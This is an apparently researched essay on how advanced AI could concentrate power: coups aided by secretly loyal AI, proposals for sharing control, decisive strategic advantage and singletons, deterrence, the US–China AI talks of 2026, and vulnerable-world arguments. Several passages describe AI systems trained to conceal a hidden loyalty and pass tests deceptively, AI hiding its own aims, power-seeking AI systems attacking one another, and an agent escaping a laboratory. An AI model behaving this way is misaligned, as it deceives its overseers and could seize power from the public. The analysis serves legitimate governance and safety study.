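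The control problem might also deter the plotters. Filan suggested that if a company can make an AI system hide its loyalty to the chief executive, the chief executive should worry that the system is also hiding aims of its own. A chief executive who already has a pleasant life might not accept even a one-in-twenty chance of handing power to a hostile AI.

Davidson was only partly persuaded. He argued that deliberately training a system to pass particular tests is much easier than having it work out for itself how to deceive everyone, so hidden loyalties could become feasible while the company still had good reason to trust its AI. He added that a company already selling the system widely must have accepted some risk that it is misaligned. But he conceded that a plotter would probably want to get the AI into the army faster than rival companies could, and that fear of misalignment would be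 a reason to hold back.

This fear protects the public only if the plotters feel it. A president who wrongly believed his AI was under control might complete a coup and then lose power to the AI. A small group would have captured the state briefly, and afterwards no human would be in charge.

### Spreading benefits and control without publishing the technology

If the danger is that a few people will have something everyone else lacks, one answer is to publish the technology. A later section examines how far openness prevents capture. Several other proposals try to spread the benefits of AI, or control over it, while developers keep their methods and weights private.

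#### Shared access and oversight

Forethought proposes sharing access to powerful AI systems. Developers would let the public use most capabilities, including strategic advice, which would be more dangerous if one person monopolized it than if everyone could use it. They would give powerful cyber capabilities first to the people who protect critical systems. They would give AI research capabilities to auditors and to employees on several teams, so that no small group could give an AI a loyalty that others could not detect. Military capabilities would stay restricted, but several parts of the government would supervise them.

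Letting outsiders use a model without releasing its weights deals directly with exclusive access, and it avoids giving terrorists their own copy. But those users depend on the owner, who can withdraw access at any time and may have a stronger system that nobody outside knows about. Access to the same model also does not mean equal power if an opposition party can run a hundred copies and the president can run a million.

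Oversight by several parties is meant to reveal such secrets and to prevent any one person from acting alone. Forethought recommends that developers report what their systems can do and how they use their computing power, including to legislators from all major parties. It also recommends that no individual command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies buy AI from several developers. Davidson suggests that one company's system might control a robot while another's could shut it down. If each system had an independent 10 percent chance of being secretly disloyal, the chance that both were would be 1 percent. This benefit would disappear if both companies used the same AI to build their systems and it gave both the same hidden loyalty.

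Overseers need AI good enough to check what they oversee, and they need protection from leaders who want to dismiss them. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but still expects the safeguards to help, partly because some people would seize power only if it were easy. Nobody knows in advance who will have that opportunity, so even an ambitious politician has reason to support rules that would stop a rival.

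A single national project would make the problem more acute. Centralisation might improve security and reduce the pressure to race, but it would leave nobody outside the project with comparable expertise to check its work. Davidson thinks a carefully designed central project could be safer than the situation in 2025, when companies faced few constraints, but he would prefer several projects under good regulation.

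Control could also be shared between countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* bases its proposal on Intelsat, the international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) The author thinks most of the gain would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

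These aims are in tension. A monopoly removes the rival projects that might otherwise monitor it, so the outcome depends on how the member states govern it. The country hosting the computers might also seize them. If the project became strong enough to overrule all its members, it would be a singleton, and its internal rules would determine whether it more closely resembled the federation or the dictatorship in the table.

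#### Windfall commitments

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) addressed the distribution of benefits by proposing that AI companies promise in advance to give away a significant share of any extremely large profits from advanced AI. The promise would take effect only if profits exceeded a substantial fraction of world economic output. That output is over 100 trillion dollars a year, so with a threshold of 1 percent, for example, a company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed a trillion dollars. Companies can agree more easily in advance, because they are giving up money they will probably never earn. O'Keefe and his colleagues argue that American corporate law permits such a commitment.

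A windfall clause would reduce inequality if a company became enormously rich and the courts could still make it pay. But the recipients would have no say in how the company used its AI, so control could stay with a small group. A company could also gain great power without making the profits that trigger the clause, for instance by using its best systems itself instead of selling them. And if its leaders had captured the state, they could ignore the contract.

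#### Open global investment

Bostrom returned to the problem in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), nine years after his report on openness. He proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people all over the world be able to own shares in them. "Open" here means open to investors, and the companies would not have to publish anything about their technology.

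The model would also reduce the risk that a government expropriates the shareholders, strengthen the companies' own governance rules, and place the companies within a government framework for responsible development. Countries could add international agreements as far as is desirable and feasible. *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) explains that both individuals and foreign governments could invest, and that versions of the model differ in how many companies take part.

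Bostrom describes the status quo as an imperfect and partial approximation of his model. He doesn't claim great confidence in the model, and offers it for comparison with better-known alternatives, such as a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project or an international laboratory like CERN. He argues that his model, though very imperfect, is more inclusive and practical than these alternatives and fits better with the incentives of those involved, especially if AGI arrives soon. This is plausible because companies, shareholders and stock markets already exist, whereas a new international organisation could take years to negotiate.

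Shares would spread both profits and votes, while a windfall clause spreads only profits. But shares would be distributed according to wealth, so a person with no savings would get neither. A few people can also control a company that many people own. If a founder owns a tenth of a company through shares that carry ten votes each, and all other shares carry one, the founder has about 53 percent of the votes. Stronger corporate governance rules could forbid this arrangement, but shareholders would still find it hard to detect a hidden loyalty in the company's AI.

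Under the model, a foreign shareholder's property is also safe only while the government of the country where the company operates respects the law. A head of state who had replaced his officials and soldiers with loyal AI would have little need to respect it. International agreements might discourage him from confiscating the shares, but they could not physically protect a data centre on his territory. Several companies could check one another's systems. A single company would offer investors a share in everything, but a would-be dictator would have only one organisation to capture.

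## How a lead in AI could or could not end in a singleton

Whether one country could overpower all the others depends on how large its lead in AI could become. In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, which KatjaGrace summarises, Bostrom asks whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world. The argument that a lead in AI could produce a singleton makes five claims:

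1. One project is ahead when AI progress speeds up.
2. The speed-up turns its lead into a large gap in capability.
3. That gap gives the project, or the state behind it, power over every rival.
4. Whoever holds this power uses it to stop rivals from catching up.
5. The resulting order lasts.

If each of the five claims had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance of all five being true would be about one in three.

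In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. He thinks such an ordinary lead could be enough to produce a singleton if the takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, is fast. Even if the second project began its own takeoff before the first had finished, it might still be far less capable when the first reached superintelligence.

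Even an extremely capable AI gives nobody a decisive advantage if its copies work for many owners with conflicting aims. KatjaGrace notes that new technologies usually end up with many such owners.

### What a four-month lead is worth

The effective training compute of leading models has been growing more than tenfold a year. At exactly tenfold, a project four months ahead of its closest rival has about 2.2 times (10^(1/3)) its rival's effective compute. Suppose automated research then makes the leader progress ten times as fast, while the rival still needs four months to reach the level the leader had when the speedup began. In those four months the leader makes 40 months of progress at the old rate, and the gap grows to about 2,150-fold (10^(10/3)).

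Measured in factors of ten, a 2,150-fold gap is more than half the distance between GPT-2 and GPT-4, while a 2.2-fold gap is about 6 percent of it.

The result depends heavily on what the rival does in the meantime.

| What happens | Gap in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Both projects progress at the old rate, four months apart | 2.2-fold |
| The leader speeds up tenfold and the rival follows four months later | 2,150-fold |
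| The rival copies or steals each advance within a month | 6.8-fold |
| Both speed up at the same moment | 2.2-fold |
| Each speeds up for two months, then returns to the old rate | 68-fold at its peak, then 2.2-fold again |

Both projects might speed up together if they use the same AI tools, sold by one of them or by a third company. The leader's head start would then shrink from four months to twelve days. This is quite likely early in a takeoff, because most improvements to the leader's system still come from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world must be improving quickly too.

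In the last row, diminishing returns end each burst of progress after two months. The leader has a 68-fold advantage for the next two months, until the rival's own burst begins and wipes it out. A temporary gap like this produces a singleton only if the leader can use it to do something that the rival cannot later undo.

Many people who expect a decisive advantage assume that the gap between the leader and its rivals will only widen. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". Its best-known proponent, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive because it could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. Under this doctrine, AI would also ease shortages of chips and energy by helping to design and build more efficient hardware. But factories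 take time to build, and a rival can use that time to catch up.

### A local jump or worldwide growth

Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have taken seriously the possibility of a fast, local takeoff, in which one project's AI improves itself while the rest of the world barely changes. Hanson and Christiano expect broad, continuous growth, with many projects learning and buying from one another.

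Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether there are still "architectural" innovations to be made, meaning single ideas with a very large effect. In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. He thought getting many details right mattered much more. If he is right, a project would need thousands of small improvements to pull far ahead, and others would find many of them too. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is some evidence against him, since it made a great difference. But its designers at Google published it in 2017, so it gave no company a lasting monopoly.

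Christiano argued that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology makes up for the group's smaller size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everybody else. Even that increase would give the team the equivalent of only a tenth of world output, which is about 100 trillion dollars a year. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely, and expected the team to sell or lease its technology long before then, because technology is more useful when more people use it.

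A commenter on KatjaGrace's post replied that the team need not outproduce the whole economy if it can defeat the world's armed forces. A team with a larger budget would also need to grow less. An organisation that spends 100 billion dollars a year needs only a hundredfold increase to reach the same tenth of world output. Christiano himself described another route, in which one resource suddenly becomes far more important. If the capacity to do AI research came to account for nearly all the value of the world's resources, a company that had held 0.01 percent of that value might hold 90 percent. He thought the change would have to be both fast and unexpected.

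In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepts Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still argues that there is a more than 30 percent chance that one project, or one AI, could take over the world if it chose to.

He argues from military history that a lead of thirty years was decisive several times in the past three centuries, or would have been if anybody had had one. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a thirty-year lead is between three years and about four months.

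Kokotajlo argues that a single project can build up such a lead without innovating faster than everyone else combined, because it can use everyone's public innovations while keeping its own secret. Suppose the leader makes 12 secret discoveries a year, the second project makes 10, and everyone else publishes 100. After three years, the leader can use 336 innovations and the second project 330, although the leader made only about a tenth of the total. The lead grows by two innovations a year, and it would grow much faster if each discovery helped a project make the next one. Without that feedback, the lead remains small, at under 2 percent in this example.

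The leader must also keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expects leaks and successful spying to become only a little more common than today, because the people and institutions involved will be much the same. He points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. AI may be easier to steal than nuclear weapons. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post observed that a country with stolen nuclear knowledge must still build reactors and obtain fissile material, whereas a country might need only a few thumb drives to start its own AI project. It would still need enough chips to run what it had stolen, but it would not have to repeat the research.

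Britain tried to hoard the technology of the early Industrial Revolution and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo replies that secrets leak more easily from a whole economy than from an AI project. He also doubts that the other projects would combine against the leader, since AI research depends on rare individuals talking face to face. If a coalition did succeed, he adds, it would become the new leader.

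Kokotajlo overstates one figure. He imagines leaks and spying narrowing the lead to six months, which he compares to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months corresponds to only 5 to 50 years, and it reaches his thirty-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast. He has shown that slow, worldwide growth does not rule out a decisive advantage, but his argument requires either growth near the top of Christiano's range or a lead of more than six months.

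### From a gap in capability to power over rivals

A project with much better AI still has to defeat its rivals before they can protect themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a contest between two power-seeking AI systems. The leader needs a certain attack time (AT) to plan and carry out an attack, the follower needs a certain defence time (DT) to prepare against it, and the follower begins after a lag (LT). The leader wins if

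AT < LT + DT.

If an attack takes 30 days, a defence 15 and the lag is 10, the follower is safe with five days to spare. If the lag is 20 days, the leader strikes five days before the defence is ready. The follower's defence must therefore be faster than the leader's attack by more than the lag. In one example, the philosophers suppose the lag is probably months, attack and defence take days, and defence takes about half as long as attack. The probability of a unipolar outcome is then at least 92 percent.

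In the model, the takeoff is the same length for both systems, so its length cancels out of the inequality. A faster takeoff may still favour the leader, as Bostrom believes, by shortening the attack time, since the leader will have improved more by the time it plans its attack.

The model assumes that each system acts as soon as it can, that the two cannot reach an agreement, and that an attack always succeeds against an unfinished defence. It fits two new AI systems better than states, because the nuclear powers finished their most important defence decades ago. A leader that wants to dominate them must find a way to undo that defence.

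Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that this is possible. They use a stricter definition than Bostrom's, under which the holder of a decisive strategic advantage can get what it wants by every kind of power, indefinitely. To gain such an advantage, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. If a rival has 500 nuclear warheads, and a surprise attack combined with missile defence stops 99 percent of them, the remaining five could still destroy five cities.

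In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. Better sensors could find hidden weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that states could defend their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

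The burden of proof lies with Aschenbrenner, because the system he describes would have to find nearly every submarine and mobile launcher at the same moment, and nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions. The interceptors would also take time to build, probably in view of satellites. A cyberattack on the rival's command systems would require far less construction, but the leader could not be certain that every launch crew had lost the ability to fire.

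### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had something like a decisive lead during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to rule the world. The first eight nuclear explosions were all American, and the ninth was the Soviet test that ended the monopoly (Carnegie Council, 2010).

The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb but too few bombs to make the Soviet Union obey. It had about nine in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. The Soviet Union had a large army in the middle of Europe. In June 1948 Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin, although their country had no bomb of its own. The American monopoly may have made Soviet leaders more careful, since they did not shoot down the planes that supplied the city.

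Nobody knew how long the American nuclear monopoly would last either. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes predictions of when other countries would get the bomb as a crucial driver of American policy. Some scientists expected the Soviet Union to need about five years, while General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, thought it might take as long as twenty. A government that expects to be ahead for twenty years has little reason to hurry, and may lose its lead before deciding how to use it.

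The United States also had reasons not to try. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to turn a decisive advantage into a singleton, partly because people are averse to risk. A government would probably decline a gamble with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed, while an AI with vast ambitions and no particular fear of destruction might accept it. A government with reliable advice from such an AI might also see better odds than American leaders did in 1946.

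Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes that experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence with the atomic bomb. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb for four years, which was not enough for it to dominate, and AI developers have rarely been even one year ahead of one another. The monopoly shows that a lead in an extremely powerful technology does not automatically end in a singleton. But unlike a bomb, a superintelligence might design more systems like itself and help run the factories that make them, so the monopoly is weaker evidence about where a lead in AI would end.

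### Sabotage, war and restraint

Rivals may sabotage the leader before they know whether it can disarm them. A state that thought a competitor was close to superintelligence could secretly corrupt its training runs, attack the software in its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. If every leading state expected this response, none would dare try for a monopoly. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this form of deterrence in 2025 and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers in the Cold War.

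Under nuclear deterrence, each side can promise in advance to retaliate after an unmistakable event, but deterrence by sabotage requires a state to act before its rival succeeds, so it must judge how close the rival is. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities like planes or missiles, and that current measures of them are imprecise. A state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. It might also find that the rival has spread its training across many sites or has already copied the finished model elsewhere.

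Threats of sabotage can therefore help preserve a multipolar world, but at some risk of war. Rendall and his colleagues think an AI race is dangerous because a country may lose it, because the race may start a war, and because humanity may lose control of the AI. They expect uncertainty about the balance of power to make war more likely, since two states could each believe they would win, for example if one did not know that the other had already broken into its military computers. A state that feared a rival could destroy its nuclear weapons might be quick to use them in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded.

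#### Promising not to dominate

Patell and Guest want the United States, if its adversaries feared that it was about to gain a decisive advantage, to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. Such a promise is hard to believe because a penalty that would deter a government from breaking its word today might look trivial compared with the gains from world domination. The government's intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or because the power itself makes domination more tempting.

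A public promise would mean little on these terms, because American voters might not punish a president who broke it to their country's advantage, and foreign states could not punish him later if the United States had already overpowered them. Patell and Guest therefore also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy its adversaries' independence. They admit that some of the most effective measures depend on technology that does not exist.

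Reassuring an adversary is easier if it is unsure of the threat. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40 percent chance that, if so, the United States would get it, and a 30 percent chance that it would then use it to subjugate China. The overall probability is 6 percent. A promise that halved the 30 percent would lower the overall probability to 3 percent, which might be enough to dissuade Beijing from a preventive war.

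The United States would have to reassure other countries about its companies too, because adversaries may act as if a government controls its leading AI company, whether or not it does. Chinese military researchers, for example, saw the capabilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system defeated human champions at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

#### When stopping is in a state's own interest

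The leading states could also agree to stop before anyone reaches superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a game in which two states each choose whether to race or pause. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that harms both. The best choice depends on how bad that catastrophe would be, how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.

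A simplified version of the game shows why states might race anyway. Suppose two equally strong states value a safe victory at 1 and defeat at 0. If both pause, each later has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If a state that races while the other pauses always finishes first, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, where 0.15 is the chance of a catastrophe and C is the harm it would do. Racing is then better than pausing only if C is less than about 2.3. If defeat were worth 0.5 instead of 0, because the winner shared the benefits, the threshold would fall to about 0.7.

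Even if a catastrophe would be very bad for both states and both would prefer to stop, they would race if each expected the other to. A state that paused alone would be sure to lose, and its pause would not make the world safer. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust. They also describe a world of Subversion, in which the leader pauses from a position of strength and the follower races to overtake it. A race is most likely when neither state is far ahead and neither fears a catastrophe enough to pause.

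Their paper is a preprint, and its model, in which two states each make one choice, is a crude picture of world politics. Its main result is still useful because it shows that a state can accept a moratorium without being altruistic, but only if it believes that superintelligence might escape everyone's control. The dominance doctrine instead assumes that the winner will control what it builds.

### How far ahead the leading developers are

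Public releases suggest that AI developers hold only short leads over one another. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Nine months later, Google announced a model that it presented as at least equal to GPT-4, and Anthropic released one a year after GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with comparable results in mathematics and programming.

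With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a lead of nine months to a year is a gap of about six- to tenfold, and a lead of four months is the 2.2-fold gap already calculated. None of these leads came close to giving a company power over a state. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic withheld details of its research from METR's published assessment to avoid speeding up its rivals, so it evidently still thought they were close.

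Anthropic once predicted, in an investor presentation quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The prediction is about later generations of models, so it is too early to say whether it is wrong. Even if it proves right, several companies trained leading models in those years, so it would leave a handful of powers rather than one.

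Rankings of released models can also hide a lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the public could use it. If one company releases each model immediately and another waits seven months, they may tie in every public ranking even though the second company's unreleased models are seven months ahead. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the transition to much faster progress, which would make public rankings least informative when a lead mattered most.

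Model rankings also leave out how many copies each company can run, which matters most if hardware limits progress. The short public leads are therefore good evidence that nobody had a decisive advantage in the past few years, but weaker evidence about how large a secret lead could become during an intelligence explosion.

### Agreement between powers, and lasting deterrence

States could also form a singleton by agreement, either by merging or by signing a treaty that creates an agency stronger than its members. They have a strong reason to consider it if the alternative is war. Suppose two equal powers each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 60 percent of everything they value. Fighting would give each an expected 20 percent of that value, while merging on equal terms would give each 50 percent.

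Such a bargain is difficult when the lead is changing. A power that expects to be much stronger in six months has little reason to accept half today. Its weaker rival might accept 30 percent, but would fear that the leader would cut that to 5 percent later. The terms will last only if something prevents the leader from changing them. However, Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky against opponents who still have significant power, which gives a leader some reason to offer good terms.

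AI might supply that protection. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could help monitor arms control agreements and might allow countries to make binding commitments. For example, an AI that both sides had inspected could control the joint forces and refuse any order that broke the treaty. Both sides would have to be sure that it had no hidden loyalty and that neither could retrain it, which is much harder to verify than a count of missiles.

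Aschenbrenner has proposed that, once it is clear the United States will win decisively, it should offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for rules against the spread of superintelligence. The weaker side would have little choice but to accept, even though it had little reason to trust the promise. It might therefore prefer to attack before the United States was ready to make the offer. If the United States could enforce the rules against everyone, the result would be a singleton, however generous the terms.

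A multipolar order could last if no power ever became able to disarm the others. Several states might own superintelligent systems, keep some weapons where the others could not reach them, and copy each new defence before a rival could exploit their lack of it. They would need no written agreement to leave each other alone, since an attack would be suicidal. But deterrence would have to work every year, and a 0.5 percent chance of failure each year adds up to a 39 percent chance over a century. A failure might leave one victor, or only several ruined countries and no singleton.

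### The US–China dialogue of autumn 2026

The two leading AI powers have begun to talk about these dangers. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. The dialogue's name is misleading because "super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for all AI. The Chinese statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the same arrangement the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

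Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the US-China dialogue on AI should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

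Those differences were plain when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Trump told the summit of Asian and Pacific leaders there that the United States would not allow any "globalist regulation" of AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the meeting was friendly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The details of the incident channel were not yet settled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

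The most substantial news came the next day, when Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In the Chinese account that Rediff cites, which is more general, Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

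President Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of military action, but Bessent's remarks don't define "major" or "involved", so a human who has ten seconds to approve an AI's plan could count as involved. Neither country has said how it would check that the other was keeping its word.

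The incident channel could be more useful. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, that made it easier to explain an accident, though it removed no weapons. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into Chinese networks, a quick warning could keep China from mistaking the accident for an attack, which would help the two rivals coexist. The dialogue does little to make a singleton by treaty more likely, because it doesn't limit what either country may build or create an agency that could overrule them.

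Exchanging test results might eventually have a larger effect if it convinced both governments that an uncontrolled superintelligence was a real danger. That belief makes a moratorium attractive in the game that Roussel and colleagues describe. In November 2026, however, both governments were still competing for the lead. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, a few weeks before their countries' trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

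## Arguments for and against each outcome

The talks between Washington and Beijing are based on the assumption that both powers will stay independent. Bostrom has long worried that a world of independent powers might be destroyed by technology it invents. He also recognises the opposite danger, that a singleton could go wrong with nobody left to replace it.

### When attack is cheaper than defence

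The most important argument for a singleton, as Bostrom (2017) presents it, has four steps:

1. At some level of technology, causing a catastrophe is much cheaper than preventing one.
2. In a multipolar world, many independent actors acquire that technology.
3. Sooner or later one of them uses it, whether by accident, for blackmail, in a war or out of a wish to destroy.
4. Only robust global coordination can prevent this.

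One argument against a multipolar outcome is the danger of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to protect against. The danger grows with the number of powers. If each of ten powers has a 0.1 percent chance per year of releasing the organism, the chance of a release within a century is 63 percent. With two powers, it is 18 percent.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom developed the argument with a thought experiment in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments would be unable to keep the method secret for long or confiscate all the glass and metal, and a few extortionists and nihilists would be enough to destroy many cities. Humanity was lucky that real atomic bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Physicists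 did not know in advance that bombs would be difficult to make.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

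Bostrom proposes two general remedies: extremely effective policing within states and strong governance above them. A singleton could provide both, but it might not choose to. A world government with an ordinary police force would still lose cities if nuclear bombs were easy to make. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would want to destroy a city whatever the punishment. To catch them in time, governments might have to watch everybody. He imagines requiring each citizen to wear a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and calculates that at 140 dollars per person per year it would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Every country would have to take part, since one state that refused could shelter the person who killed billions.

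Other vulnerabilities come from states. If a new weapon let whoever struck first safely destroy the enemy's forces, two governments that both wanted peace might still attack out of fear. A singleton could forbid the weapon, whereas better policing within each state would not help and might make things worse by letting governments mobilise their people more completely.

Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable to small groups. In his 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had not seen a data series showing that such groups can do more and more damage with guns, poison, germs or computer hacking. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had compared weapons by an index of lethality. Sandberg found that a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large support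 teams.

Hanson's objection weakens any claim that disaster is close. It does much less to weaken the vulnerable world hypothesis itself, which requires only one sufficiently bad invention at some point in the future. A steady record of harmless inventions is weak evidence that a rare catastrophic one will never come. One commenter on Hanson's post added that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build, which matters especially for AI because model weights are easy to copy.

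Even so, Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson also warns against basing policy on extreme cases, because equally extreme cases count against more government, and nobody knows how to weigh one set against the other.

#### Does attack really win?

The argument starts from the claim that the balance between offence and defence depends on how much each side invests. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate this with software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one. The defender repairs one flaw, and there is a 99 percent chance that the attacker has found a different one. If both have time to find all 100, the defender repairs everything and the attack fails. Cheap, tireless AI programmers could therefore make computer networks safer than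 they have ever been, provided defenders can use them before attackers do.

Software is relatively easy to defend because one patch can protect a billion computers overnight, whereas a vaccine takes much longer to test and distribute. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* argues that publishing a software vulnerability often helps the defence, but that the balance varies between fields and researchers cannot assume it will be the same for AI.

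Bostrom's argument requires attackers to have a permanent advantage in only one dangerous field. If each of ten such fields had an independent 10 percent chance of permanently favouring the attacker, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one did. This makes the first step of the argument fairly plausible, although nobody can estimate the real probabilities.

The fourth step is weaker, because narrower measures may be enough. Bostrom himself suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, instead of letting anybody buy a machine to make it. States could agree on that without creating an authority over taxes and borders. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes acting earlier, by mapping which future technologies are possible and which are dangerous, so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones. Such a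 map would help only if somebody could stop every laboratory from using it to develop those technologies, which brings back the coordination problem.

Ćirković also argues, more troublingly for Bostrom, that totalitarian governments may increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is not evidence of how common such people are, but the mechanism is believable. If worldwide surveillance stopped 99 percent of 8,000 would-be destroyers, 80 would get through. If it also embittered enough people to double the number of would-be destroyers, 160 would get through. That would still be a great improvement if each could destroy only one city, but no improvement if any one of them could destroy the world.

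### Arms races

An arms race is a coordination problem that any singleton could solve, and it is costly even if no war follows. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) lists five conditions that such a problem requires. One is that restraint is difficult to enforce, which would not be true under a singleton.

Independent states sometimes restrain themselves without a world government. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War and has roughly 12,000 today. Game theorists explain this partly by noting that states face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 points a year to each state and mutual arming is worth 1, while a state that arms secretly gets 5 for one year before its rival arms too. Cheating then gains a state 2 points in the first year but loses it 2 in every later year, so a state that cares enough about later years does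 better by not cheating.

The calculation changes if cheating can win the whole contest. A state that used its secret year to gain a decisive strategic advantage would not have to fear any response, and could keep collecting 5 for as long as it liked. This is the best reason to think that restraint over nuclear weapons may not carry over to AI, since no state could win a final victory with nuclear weapons after 1949. If no lead in AI can be decisive, the contest is repeated and the case for a singleton is weaker.

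Dasdan is more pessimistic, arguing that AI will be harder to control than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons because its civilian and military uses are inseparable and inspectors cannot easily verify what anyone is doing. He cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on such weapons. But two countries already fighting for survival have little reason to hold back, so the example is weak evidence of how states at peace would behave. His article is also a preliminary working paper.

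Bostrom notes that the winner of an arms race might seize enormous resources, whereas a singleton created beforehand could have distributed the benefits more fairly. But a state that expects to win has little reason to accept equal shares.

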